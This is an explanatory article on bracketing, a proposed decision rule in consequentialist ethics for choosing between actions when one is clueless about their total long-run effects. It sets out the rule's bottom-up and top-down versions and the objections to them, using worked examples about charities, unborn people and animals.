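# Bracketing: setting aside effects one is clueless about when choosing between actions

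## Cluelessness: why an action's total consequences may be impossible to compare

Bracketing is a decision rule for people who want to do the most good but cannot tell whether the total consequences of one action are better or worse than those of another. Under this rule, they compare the two actions only on the effects they can compare and set the rest aside. Kollin, Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé (2025) introduced the rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness* on 8 September 2025. Clifton (2025) published a less formal account, *Bracketing cluelessness*, on 24 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time. On 29 October, DiGiovanni posted an extension of the rule from consequences to moral views.

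Bracketing is a response to a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on how good its consequences are. All the consequences count, including those centuries away, and we can foresee very few of them. Here, a person is clueless when they cannot say that one action's expected total consequences are better than, worse than, or equal to another's. Other moral theories also face this problem to some extent, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

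### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman pressed this worry in a 2000 paper. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates it with a story about Johann Kühberger, the music director of Passau cathedral, who told his successor that he had once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Less dramatic acts can have equally far-reaching effects, since anyone whose choices affected when Kühberger's parents met or conceived him also contributed to the rescue.

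Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, makes the same point with an act as small as helping an old lady across the road. The help slightly changes the timing of the rest of her journey and her helper's, and of the journeys of people they delay. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then an effect of the help.

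The number of altered identities grows from one generation to the next, so such effects do not fade over time, contrary to what G. E. Moore suggested and J. J. C. Smart asserted with his image of ripples on a pond. The good and bad unforeseen effects will also only partly cancel. Greaves appeals to the theory of random walks, which shows that if each of *n* independent effects adds or subtracts the same amount with equal probability, the expected size of the total grows in proportion to √*n*. The total, good or bad, will very probably be far larger than the value of one safe crossing. Nobody is entitled to much more than 50 per cent confidence about which act will turn out better.

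Greaves thinks this is harmless for decisions, though, because we choose on expected value rather than actual outcomes. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so we can decide on the visible benefit.

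Lenman had rejected this reasoning because it needs a principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign equal probabilities where the evidence favours neither side. In its general form, that principle contradicts itself. A book of unknown colour has a probability of one half of being red if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller probability if we list the colours singly. Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that everyone needs some restricted version of it. We use one when we give even odds to a coin we know nothing about, and medical statisticians use one when they begin a trial from a flat prior. The old lady example is therefore a case of *simple* cluelessness, which doesn't prevent us from choosing.

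*Complex* cluelessness is harder to dismiss. In these cases, we have specific reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be substantially better and specific reasons to think the opposite, with no clear way to weigh them against each other. For example, the arguments that the world is overpopulated are not symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the fact that neither set is conclusive does not by itself justify giving the two claims equal probability.

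### The two charities

Mogensen applies this problem to a donor choosing between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for critically ill children, at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that this does as much good as saving a young child's life for every $757 to $3,197 spent. Peter Singer, who compares the two charities in a book on effective giving, observes that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal, and that here we have no reason to think it is.

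Saving children may enlarge the population, or it may shrink it, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population would put more strain on land and wildlife, and would probably produce more inventions. Either change could very slightly alter the chance that humanity goes extinct. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, even a very slight change in that chance matters a great deal. Nick Bostrom has estimated that cutting it by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts therefore comes from effects on which the evidence is thin and conflicting.

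### Imprecise probabilities and maximality

The orthodox advice to such a donor is to assign a probability to each outcome and maximise expected value. Kollin and colleagues instead represent the donor's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, the credal set (Greaves and Mogensen say "representor"). Such beliefs are called imprecise probabilities.

They argue that any single probability would be arbitrary. A donor who settles on a 40 per cent chance that the nets will hasten the depletion of resources has no grounds for preferring 40 to 35 or 50. They also argue that an imprecise belief fits poor evidence better. James Joyce proposes that the credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, and in the donor's case a great many distributions are. They think assigning precise probabilities to these distributions would not help, since those probabilities would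 be as arbitrary as the numbers they replaced.

Unawareness, which means not having conceived of some of the possibilities that matter, strengthens both reasons. The donor can group these possibilities as "everything I have not thought of", but has very little basis for assigning that group a probability or a value. DiGiovanni, who argues at length from unawareness, denies that we may assume the unknown possibilities balance out. Discovering one of them should change what we expect of the others, and our evidence suggests changes in several directions at once.

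One rule for choosing with a credal set is maximality, under which an action is permissible unless some alternative is determinately better, meaning that every distribution in the set ranks that alternative higher. Mogensen argues that a reasonable donor's set will include at least one distribution on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good. On others, the nets do more. Neither gift is determinately better, so both are permissible and neither is required. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that the set must be this wide and relies on intuition for that step. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports it while giving long-term effects due weight and acknowledging the full uncertainty.

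Kollin and colleagues illustrate the case with invented numbers. The expected total value of the gift to Make-A-Wish is 6 on every distribution. For the malaria charity, it falls from 15 to −60 as the probability that the gift leads to resource depletion rises from 30 to 80 per cent. If the nets become slightly more effective, adding 1 to the value of that gift on every distribution, the range becomes −59 to 16, which still includes 6. The extra unit would have settled the choice if the two gifts had been exactly equal in value, but here it does not. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it means that a clueless donor cannot treat the choice as a tie and let a small visible advantage break it. The malaria charity would need an improvement of more than 66 to have the higher expected value on every distribution, over six times the 10 units that the model assigns to the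 child whom the nets save.

Kollin and colleagues reject discounting future welfare, partly because they agree with Frank Ramsey that it has no ethical defence. They add that discounting would not address the donor's cluelessness, since we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. They object similarly to ignoring very improbable outcomes, because how likely an effect is and how well we can assess it are separate matters. Nor can the donor rely on long-run effects washing out. The random walk is evidence against this for actual outcomes, and for expected outcomes it would require the symmetry that complex cases lack.

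Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument, the move from one probability distribution to many. Greaves leaves open that a rational person just settles on some probabilities, by whatever means. Expected value would then give an answer, and these cases would be no different from others. She also observes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children likewise involves weighty reasons on both sides that seem incommensurable, and most people live with that without much distress. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay of August 2026, compares the worry to radical scepticism, since we would have almost no beliefs left if we had to give up every conclusion we could not prove to a doubter's satisfaction. That seems a fair reply to anyone who demands proof. It less clearly answers the charge of arbitrariness, since someone making that charge asks only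 for some reason to favour one number over its neighbours.

### Two challenges to maximality

Other critics accept the credal set but dispute the rule for choosing between actions. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which ran from 17 to 23 August, grew out of a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. He concludes that, on impartial grounds alone, we are not justified in preferring any action to any other. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the competition's 76 essays.

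Elliott Thornley's essay, one of the winners, uses a defect that Mogensen had already noted. With three or more options, maximality can permit an action that isn't best on any distribution. Suppose you know so little about some claim X that your credal set includes probabilities for it below 1 per cent and above 99 per cent. You can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain. On every distribution, at least one of the two gambles saves at least 50 lives in expectation, so saving the one life is never best. Maximality still permits it, because neither gamble is better than it on every distribution.

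Now let a fair coin choose between the gambles. If *p* is the probability of X, the expected number of lives saved is

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50,

whatever *p* may be. The coin toss is determinately better than saving one life. The result generalises, under some mild mathematical conditions: whenever an action is best on no distribution, some lottery over the available actions beats it on all of them. So some comparisons survive cluelessness. Thornley holds that we ought to avoid actions that are best nowhere, and may choose any action that is uniquely best on at least one distribution.

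This doesn't affect a choice between the two charities alone, since each gift is best on some distribution. It could matter if there were a third charity. Mogensen considers a distribution on which Make-A-Wish is the better choice because population growth is expected to be harmful. On that distribution, a family-planning charity would presumably be better still, although he is not sure that a suitably reliable one exists.

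Clifton called the argument thought-provoking but did not accept its practical conclusion, because being best on one distribution is weak support for an action that may look terrible on another. He also doubted that we can tell which actions qualify. Thornley rules out a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish because reflection could hardly show that it is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, but the same test could also rule out a gift of almost any definite size to any charity. Thornley answers that extreme actions, such as giving away all one's money, can pass. Clifton also objected that you know before tossing the coin that, however it lands, you will be left with a gamble you do not prefer to saving the one life.

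Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, objects that maximality gives every distribution a veto. Suppose that the expected value of acting, compared with doing nothing, runs from a hair below zero to a million. The comparison is indeterminate. A scrap of evidence that lifts the lower end a hair above zero then makes acting determinately better, while the far larger considerations that were there all along had no effect on the verdict. Vinding would let betterness come in degrees. Where the range runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, one candidate measure of how much better it is to act is

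*D* = (*l* + *u*) / (*u* − *l*).

*D* is near 1 when almost the whole range lies above zero, 0 when the range is balanced around zero, and near −1 when almost all of it lies below. When neither of two uncertain actions is better on every distribution, Vinding compares them by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. He offers both formulas as illustrations and expects that better ones exist.

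One judge replied that the midpoint comparison violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the verdict. Vinding concedes the reversal but is not convinced that it is a defect. Another judge thought that maximality settles a yes-or-no question, whether one action is preferable, and asked how a graded answer relates to it. DiGiovanni replied that indeterminacy returns at the next level, because he sees no reason to consider the upper end of the range larger or smaller in magnitude than the lower end.

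The formula's result depends heavily on those ends, as the donation figures show. The malaria charity's midpoint is −22.5 against 6 for Make-A-Wish, so the formula favours Make-A-Wish to degree 0.76. If the highest admissible probability of depletion is 40 per cent instead of 80, the malaria charity's range becomes 0 to 15, and the formula favours the malaria charity to degree 0.2. It is hard to imagine what evidence would fix that limit. Vinding maintains that the band of unclear cases will still be much narrower than under maximality, which is plausible where we know the ends of the range at least roughly.

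The organisers had also offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, either a decisive critique of DiGiovanni's argument or an original solution to the problem. The judges did not award this prize and reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The offer remains open.

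## The rule and its two versions

To apply bracketing, the donor has to divide the total consequences of the two gifts into parts and find the parts on which the gifts can be compared. Kollin and colleagues define two ways of doing this.

Both versions of bracketing are rivals to maximising expected total value. According to both, cluelessness about some effects does not cancel the reasons that come from effects we can compare, and we ought to act on those reasons. A donor who brackets does not assume that the visible effects are a fair guide to the whole, as people often do when they ignore remote effects for lack of time. Those people would change their minds if a full calculation went the other way.

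### Two ways to bracket

Both versions start from a list of locations of value, the units whose welfare one adds up. Kollin and colleagues mostly speak of beneficiaries as the locations, though a location could also be a short stretch of someone's life or a region of spacetime. They assume that the number of locations is finite and that values are on a common scale, so one can add them.

Take two actions A and B, a group *J* of locations and a distribution *P* from the credal set. The expected advantage of A over B for that group is

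*D*(*J*, *P*) = Σ [Eₚ(uᵢ | A) − Eₚ(uᵢ | B)], summing over every location *i* in *J*,

where uᵢ is the value at location *i* and Eₚ is the expectation under *P*. A is determinately better for *J* if *D* is never negative and is positive on at least one distribution. The two are determinately equal if *D* is zero on all of them. If *D* is positive on some distributions and negative on others, the comparison is indeterminate. A tie on a few distributions therefore doesn't stop a comparison from being determinate, which turns out to matter in the donation case.

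In *bottom-up bracketing*, you compare actions A and B at each location separately and drop the locations where the comparison is indeterminate. You then add up each action's values over the remaining locations and compare the totals. Let *K* be the set of every location *i* for which the comparison on {*i*} alone is determinate. A ranks above B exactly when A is determinately better for *K*. If *K* is empty, there is no ranking.

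*Top-down bracketing* compares A and B for groups. A bracket-set is any non-empty group for which the comparison is determinate, and it is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. A ranks above B if A is determinately better for at least one maximal bracket-set and B is determinately better for none. If M is the collection of maximal bracket-sets, the condition is that *D*(*J*, *P*) ≥ 0 for every *J* in M and every *P*, with *D*(*J*, *P*) > 0 at least once. If M is empty, A and B are again unranked.

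Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups because what is best for a few people can give way to what is best for more people, as long as we can still compare the actions. If adding people only makes the comparison indeterminate, the earlier verdict stands. Unlike bottom-up bracketing, top-down bracketing is therefore guaranteed never to contradict a determinate comparison of total value. If A is determinately better than B for everyone taken together, the whole population is the only maximal bracket-set, so A ranks above B.

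### The two charities again

The donation model has three locations: a child the bed nets would save, a child whose wish would be granted, and the future. The payoffs below are listed in that order.

| | Resources depleted | Resources not depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, the probability of depletion is 0.3. Suppose that under the malaria gift this probability, *d*, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The value of the future is then 50 − 150*d*, which ranges from 20 down to −70, compared with 5 under Make-A-Wish. The total value is between −60 and 30 for the malaria gift and 6 for the Make-A-Wish gift.

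Kollin and colleagues instead print a range of 0.3 to 0.8. With that range, Make-A-Wish is at least as good for the future on every distribution, so the verdict they report does not follow. They had posted no correction by August 2026. The table gives the malaria gift's advantage over Make-A-Wish for every possible group, under both ranges.

| Group | *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 | *d* from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
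| Malaria child | 10 | 10 |
| Wish child | −1 | −1 |
| Future | −75 to 15 | −75 to 0 |
| Both children | 9 | 9 |
| Malaria child and future | −65 to 25 | −65 to 10 |
| Wish child and future | −76 to 14 | −76 to −1 |
| All three | −66 to 24 | −66 to 9 |

With the wider range, every group that includes the future is indeterminate. Bottom-up bracketing drops the future and compares the gifts by their effects on the two children, where the malaria gift is better by 9. Top-down bracketing gives the same result, because the two children together form the only maximal bracket-set.

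With the printed range, Make-A-Wish is determinately better for the future, so bottom-up bracketing keeps all three locations, and their total is indeterminate. Top-down bracketing has two maximal bracket-sets. One contains the two children, and the other contains the wish child and the future. The two sets favour different gifts, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking either.

The slip is easy to repair, but it shows that the choice can depend heavily on exactly where the credal set ends. Bottom-up bracketing favours the malaria gift once the lower end of the range drops below 0.3. Top-down bracketing favours it only once the lower end drops below about 0.293, because above that the combined effects on the wish child and the future still favour Make-A-Wish. No forecast of population and resources could justify a distinction that fine, so Vinding's complaint that maximality gives a single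 distribution too much influence also applies here.

The case also shows why bracketing is a rival theory. A donor who assigned a single probability above 0.36 to depletion under the malaria gift would choose Make-A-Wish. At a probability of one half, for example, the donor would value the malaria gift at −15. A donor who brackets chooses the malaria gift while admitting that Make-A-Wish is better under many of the distributions in the credal set.

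### Groups that disagree

Bracketing does not resolve every conflict. Suppose you know so little about an event *e* that your credal set includes every probability from 0 to 1. Action A gives Ann one unit of welfare if *e* happens and nothing otherwise. Action B gives Ben one unit if *e* does not happen and nothing otherwise.

A is determinately better for Ann, by *p*, and B is determinately better for Ben, by 1 − *p*. For the pair, the advantage of A is 2*p* − 1, which could be anything from −1 to 1. Ann alone and Ben alone are therefore both maximal bracket-sets, and they favour different actions, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking. Bottom-up bracketing keeps both people but cannot compare the totals. Either action is permissible, which seems right, since their interests are opposed and we have no idea whose is larger.

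So a comparison can be determinate for each person but indeterminate for the group. The reverse can also happen, and in that case the two versions give different results.

### A better total in every state

Keep the same event and the same ignorance about it, and let the actions affect three people.

| | If *e* happens: Ann, Ben, Cara | If *e* does not happen: Ann, Ben, Cara |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
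| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Ann is better off by 1 under A, whatever happens. Ben expects 10*p* under A and 20(1 − *p*) under B, so A is better for him only if *p* exceeds two thirds. Cara expects 10(1 − *p*) under A and 20*p* under B, so A is better for her only if *p* is below one third. Both comparisons are indeterminate, so bottom-up bracketing drops Ben and Cara, keeps Ann, and favours A.

Yet the total is 11 under A and 20 under B in both states. Bottom-up bracketing therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an action is better if its total outcome is better in every possible state. B has the higher expected total under every distribution in the credal set, so cluelessness about the total cannot justify the result. Top-down bracketing favours B, because the comparison for all three people together is determinate. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for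 this reason.

The example also counts against Super-Strong Pareto, a principle that bottom-up bracketing satisfies. Strong Pareto ranks an action higher if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Super-Strong Pareto requires only that the action be determinately better for someone and not determinately worse for anyone. The two principles agree when we can compare the actions for each person. When we can't, Super-Strong Pareto is much stronger, and in this example it ranks A higher, which violates statewise dominance.

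The bottom-up version still has this problem if it is patched to follow the total whenever that is determinate and to drop individuals only when it isn't. Kollin and colleagues show this by adding a stranger who stands to gain or lose 100 from the choice, depending on some unrelated matter about which we are equally ignorant. This makes the overall total indeterminate, so the patched rule drops Ben, Cara and the stranger, and favours A because it is better for Ann. Yet B is still determinately better for Ben and Cara as a pair, by 10.

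Top-down bracketing has its own oddity, which appears if we add Dan, whose stakes are the same as Ann's. For Ann and Ben alone, the only maximal bracket-set is Ann, so A ranks higher. For Cara and Dan alone, it is Dan, so A ranks higher again. For all four together, B wins by 20 to 12 in both states. Two charities, each responsible for one pair, would therefore both choose A, but a merged charity would choose B. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because Ben and Cara provide a strong reason for B only when considered together, and splitting the group separates them. Their explanation is convincing, but it means that anyone using the rule must first decide whose welfare to include.

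### Persons before totals

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that won a prize in the August competition, defends the bottom-up version. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual persons, so we should determine each person's verdict before adding anything up. Ann would ask us to choose A and could object if we chose B. Given our beliefs about how the choice will affect them, Ben and Cara have no objection to either action. On this view, an altruist should side with the only person who has a complaint.

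On this view, two dominance principles conflict in the example, one about persons and one about states, and Kollin and colleagues favored the one about states too quickly. *Impartial Partially* holds that whether the resulting view still counts as consequentialism matters less than whether it is impartial and concerned only with how people fare, which it is.

The essay supports the person-first order with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. Everyone then becomes 100 units better off. The line still has exactly one person at each level, so the overall distribution shows no improvement, although every person has gained. According to Impartial Partially, such cases do not establish bottom-up bracketing by themselves, but are meant to show that pooling people can erase facts that matter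 morally.

With finitely many people, though, pooling erases nothing of that kind, because the difference between two totals is the sum of the differences for each person. In the three-person example, it is the bottom-up version that discards the information that whichever of Ben and Cara gets nothing under B, the other gets 20. It is hard to see why someone who cares about both of them should ignore that.

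Two choices in the top-down version also need defending. Impartial Partially asks why we should use groups that cannot be enlarged rather than those with the most members, and why a maximal bracket-set of one person should have the same veto as one that includes almost everybody. Kollin and colleagues allow other ways of combining the verdicts if they preserve every ranking their own rule gives. That condition would prevent the veto from becoming stronger, but it doesn't explain why a one-person set should have a veto at all.

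Mogensen doubted that Super-Strong Pareto supports A in the three-person example. We can call whoever would be at 20 if you chose B "Twiggy." Twiggy is Cara if *e* happens and Ben if it does not. Either way, Twiggy gets 20 under B and 0 under A, so A is determinately worse for someone.

The relabelling changes the bottom-up verdict too. Whichever of Ben and Cara is not Twiggy gets 10 under A and nothing under B, so all three comparisons are now determinate. A is better by 10 for that person and by 1 for Ann, while B is better by 20 for Twiggy. Bottom-up bracketing therefore keeps everyone and favours B. The same rule gives opposite verdicts on the same facts, depending on how we pick out the people. Mogensen concludes that Pareto principles of this sort may deepen our uncertainty, since we would also need to know the right way to individuate people.

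A defender can reply that Ben and Cara are people, whereas "Twiggy" is a description that fits one or the other. This is a good answer for existing people whom we can identify, but a weaker one for people not yet born, whom a donor can pick out only by description.

Even so, Clifton, who co-wrote the original paper, called the essay's case compelling, and his co-author DiGiovanni said it had moved him towards the bottom-up version. DiGiovanni thinks moments of people's lives are even more plausible sources of altruistic reasons than whole persons. Neither author expects the best-motivated version to settle many real choices.

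### Whether an indeterminate effect gives no reason

Both versions assume that we may ignore effects we cannot compare when choosing between actions. Kollin and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who denies that this follows from the ordinary idea of weighing reasons. If neither action is better for Ben and they are not equally good for him either, the reasons concerning him do not exactly balance, so adding a small reason concerning Ann need not make one action better overall.

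A donor who is clueless about total value accepts insensitivity to mild sweetening, which means that a small improvement to one option need not make it better than the other. Bracketing preserves this insensitivity in some cases but not others. If the malaria gift provides an extra unit of value to the future, the comparison for the future stays indeterminate. If the gift instead provides that unit to a separate person, and nobody else's comparison is determinate, the unit settles the whole choice. Someone who finds the first result natural may ask why it should matter so much where the unit goes.

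Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden's objection begs the question. They argue that there is no agreed model of weighing reasons, and they propose that a person for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason for or against either action. They note that Katie Steele reached a similar conclusion about such objections, unless the objector can supply a more compelling principle. They grant that they still need a positive argument for bracketing, and they appeal to cases such as the nets, where bracketing gives the common-sense answer.

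Impartial Partially finds that reply incomplete and offers a weighing model on which Super-Strong Pareto does follow. In this model, one weighs *contrastive* reasons, which are reasons to choose one action rather than the other, and each comes from a person's whole prospect. Conflicting considerations within Ben's prospect count in the weighing between people only if they resolve into a verdict; otherwise, Ben contributes nothing to it.

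That makes the model consistent, but its results depend mostly on the decision that conflicts must be resolved within each person. When Ann's and Ben's interests conflict and we cannot say whose is larger, the model leaves the choice open, but when Ben's own prospects conflict in the same way, it treats the result as no reason at all. Only the moral importance of the boundary between persons could justify this difference, and someone who brackets over regions of spacetime cannot appeal to it.

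DiGiovanni raised a further doubt before the paper appeared. He thought that if bracketing favours the nets, the case for them is arguably not as strong as it would be if all the other effects cancelled out in expectation. He still cares about those effects, and they seem to him to provide reasons on both sides that he cannot weigh, so he was unsure how morally urgent the verdict was.

Impartial Partially replies that this worry would also apply to cases where it is mistaken. In one example, an action saves a life and also has an enormous long-run effect, with a well-justified probability of one half that it is good and one half that it is bad. The expected long-run effect is zero, so we should save the life, even though the actual long-run effect will be far larger than the benefit of saving it. The essay asks why indeterminacy should make saving the life less urgent if this doesn't.

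In the example, the long-run effect counts for zero because the possible benefits and harms cancel out. If the odds of harm rose to 51 per cent, it would outweigh the life. In a clueless case, however, a similar shift in the evidence would usually leave the comparison indeterminate, so the long-run effects would still count for nothing.

DiGiovanni called the reply a fair point and narrowed his doubt. He agrees that if reasons come from whole persons, people for whom the comparison is indeterminate provide none. But he questions how much a bracketing verdict should count against other moral considerations, and his intuitions on this vary. He thinks he is probably clueless about how his choices affect his own and his loved ones' welfare over their whole lives. Yet if he could spare one of them some pointless pain in the near future, and bracketing over periods of their lives favoured doing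 so, he would give that verdict a good deal of weight.

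## Objections: what counts as a separate effect, and rankings that go in circles

Bracketing over periods of someone's life can give a verdict where bracketing over whole lives gives none. So the result depends on the units the rule starts from, and critics have asked what makes any set of units the right one.

### Dividing up the effects

DiGiovanni raised this problem in 2025 against an informal version of the idea. A donor might say that she is confident the nets save lives and clueless about all their other effects taken together. She could equally single out one fairly likely future that contains an astronomical number of happy lives. She could then say that her gift makes this future less likely, because it might raise the risk of extinction, and that she is clueless about everything else. The first division favours the gift and the second counts against it, so without a reason to prefer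 one division, she can get whichever answer she likes.

The formal rule blocks this move. The donor has to list the locations of value before she compares anything, and she has to count everything that might happen at a location before she keeps or drops it. The happy future that her gift makes less likely is only one way things might go for the people who come later, so she can't keep that possibility and discard the others. Impartial Partially gives this reply in defense of using persons as the locations. Top-down bracketing also prevents the donor from picking a convenient group, because it takes every maximal bracket-set into account.

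A fixed list of locations still does not guarantee a verdict. In a case from the EA Forum, Emily, a sniper, is aiming at a terrorist four miles away who is holding a child. Nobody can predict where the bullet will go at that range, but firing will hurt Emily's shoulder. Setting aside the effects on the terrorist and the child might seem to imply that she should not fire, to spare her shoulder.

Suppose the shot has a 1 to 5 per cent chance of killing the terrorist, which would be worth 100 to his future victims. It also has a 1 to 5 per cent chance of killing the child, a loss of 100 to the child, and the two chances can vary independently. Firing is 0.1 worse for Emily because of her shoulder. Holding fire is better for the child and Emily taken together, while firing is better for the future victims and Emily taken together. Counting everyone, the shot's expected advantage ranges from −4.1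 to 3.9. Top-down bracketing has two maximal bracket-sets that support opposite choices, and bottom-up bracketing keeps everyone and cannot compare the totals, so neither version implies that Emily should hold fire. The commenter who proposed the case at first had a strong intuition that she should, but mostly lost it after working through the alternatives.

### People who may never exist

If the locations are people, nearly every choice may have this structure, because small changes in timing alter who is conceived. Suppose action A benefits Ann by 1 and gives Pat a chance of being born into a life worth 10, while action B gives Quinn a chance of such a life. Pat can exist only under A, and Quinn only under B. Each chance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone who never exists has zero welfare.

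| Group | Advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1 |
| Pat | 2 to 8 |
| Quinn | −8 to −2 |
| Ann and Pat | 3 to 9 |
| Ann and Quinn | −7 to −1 |
| Pat and Quinn | −6 to 6 |
| All three | −5 to 7 |

Ann and Pat form one maximal bracket-set, and Ann and Quinn form another. These sets favour different actions, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking. Bottom-up bracketing keeps all three people and also gives no ranking. A real choice would involve an enormous number of people like Pat and Quinn, and DiGiovanni's objection would apply again in a new form, because the happy people whom an action might prevent now count as separate locations.

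Using regions of spacetime avoids the conflict. If Pat and Quinn would live in the same place at the same time, the comparison for that region runs from −6 to 6, so we drop it. Ann's region is then the only maximal bracket-set, so A ranks higher. For this reason, Clifton thinks regions give bracketing a much better chance of guiding action. Kollin and colleagues also suggest using regions for the distant future, where we can seldom identify individual beneficiaries.

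Regions, however, have no interests, and Clifton concedes that they do not seem to matter morally. Still, bracketing by region settles more cases than bracketing by units that do matter, which rarely settles any, and he is open to the idea that regions are the best we can do. Using regions also requires an arbitrary choice of grid size, which can change the verdict. In the earlier three-person case, bottom-up bracketing dropped Ben and Cara and favoured A. If both of them live in one region, that region is determinately better off under B, by 10, so bottom-up bracketing favours B instead. Top-down bracketing favours B whether or not they are grouped.

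Clifton thinks infinite ethics, which deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, may offer an argument for using regions rather than persons. Theorists in that field also compare worlds location by location, and comparing by person leaves many more worlds incomparable than comparing by region. In an example from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, people stand in an infinite line, and we must let either every second or every fifth person be killed. Letting every second person be killed seems clearly worse.

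Impartial Partially disagrees. Every tenth person dies either way and so has no stake in the choice. Each option also kills infinitely many people whom the other would spare, and we can pair these two groups off one to one, so we have no net reason to save either. Amanda Askell likewise accepts widespread incomparability, because she thinks ethics is about people's welfare, not how it is spread over space and time. This view is consistent but hard to accept, because in every stretch of ten people, the first option kills four whom the second would spare, while the second kills only one whom the first would spare.

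### Counterparts and moments

The conflict between Pat and Quinn depends on assigning zero welfare to people who never exist, which many philosophers reject. Charles Blackorby and colleagues hold that we cannot assess a prospect for a person who is not alive in every possible state, and Mogensen finds it incredible that a non-existent person has any level of welfare.

We can also make the comparison using a counterpart relation, which matches a person in one possible world with someone who plays a similar role in another. If Quinn is Pat's counterpart, we can compare how well life goes for whichever of them exists, and the result is indeterminate, as it was for the region. Kollin and colleagues mention one such relation from Christopher Meacham, who matches people by their role in moral reasoning.

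Clifton raised this problem in response to the bottom-up essay in August 2026, and DiGiovanni agreed. Suppose that Alice will have a happy life if we choose A and will never exist if we choose B. If we count her welfare under B as zero, she counts in favour of A, and the total across all people like her will presumably be indeterminate. If she has a suitable counterpart under B, we may be able to bracket her out, but this fits badly with a view that treats each separate person as a source of reasons.

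The essay's author agreed that inventing a counterpart for Alice was hopeless, and thought that a welfare of zero was invented too. But if her life under A would be terrible, that is surely a reason to choose B, so she can't be left out. Suppose her life would be worth −10, her chance of existing under A could be anything from 0 to 1, and A also saves Mel from malaria, a benefit of 5. The sum then ranges from −5 to 5, so both actions are permissible. The author thinks this is the right answer, because there is a reason for A on Mel's behalf and a reason against it on Alice's, and nobody can say which is stronger. If Alice's life might equally turn out happy, she has no complaint against either action, and the benefit to Mel decides in favour of A.

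DiGiovanni accepted that giving no guidance in such cases is not a flaw in the theory. It does weaken the essay's claim to preserve guidance for action, which its author narrowed to cases where guidance is plausibly available. Another commenter tried to defend the idea of counterparts by appealing to common causes. On this view, we regard Alice as the same person in two possible worlds partly because her psychology has the same causes in both, and different people's psychologies also share causes, such as common ancestors, to a lesser degree. He added that if a theory almost never guides action, he will look for one that does.

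The essay's author also suggested treating a tiny enough chance of terrible suffering as a minor matter for the person who faces it. Any particular person centuries from now is extremely unlikely to exist, so each of them would count for little. But chickens would also count for little, because a decision that puts millions more of them into factory farms gives each particular unconceived chicken only a minute chance of that life. The author called this troubling and proposed moments of experience as better units.

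Using moments instead of persons as the units also helps with another case. Suppose that an act gives you a tasty snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will badly cut someone in a hundred years. The act also has effects after your death that you cannot assess. These might more than make up for the injury, so you are clueless about the act's overall effect on the injured person's life. Bracketing over persons therefore sets that person aside but still counts you, so it favors taking the snack. Bracketing over moments counts the cut, because it is a determinate harm to the moment in which it happens, and the cut easily outweighs the snack.

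DiGiovanni does not think moments solve the wider problem. Whether a particular moment of experience occurs is at least as sensitive to small changes as whether a particular person exists. Some future moments will occur only if a gift backfires and others only if it does not, so they form conflicting bracket-sets, as Pat and Quinn did. This is why he and Clifton doubt that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide action.

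### Farmed and wild animals

Conflicts can remain even when we consider only the near future. Clifton gives the example of a campaign that persuades people to eat fewer animal products. The campaign spares farmed animals terrible suffering, but it also reduces farming, which leaves more land for wild animals. If their lives contain more suffering than happiness, the campaign may do harm by letting more of them exist. He offers this as an illustration, not a considered view of any actual campaign.

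Suppose the campaign is worth 10 to the farmed animals and between −30 and −2 to the wild ones. The total runs from −20 to 8, so we can't compare the two options when we count both groups. If we start with the farmed animals and add other locations until one more would make the comparison indeterminate, we get a maximal bracket-set on which the campaign is better. If we start with the wild animals, we get one on which it is worse. Bracketing then gives no more guidance than maximality does.

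If the range for wild animals instead runs from −30 to 5, because we are no longer sure that their lives are bad, the comparison for them becomes indeterminate. We then drop them and favour the campaign because of its effects on farmed animals, so knowing less has given us a firmer verdict. DiGiovanni observes that people with different ethical views could therefore reach different verdicts. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering may be confident that wild animals' lives are bad and so find the campaign optional, while a classical utilitarian who is clueless about those lives would have to support it.

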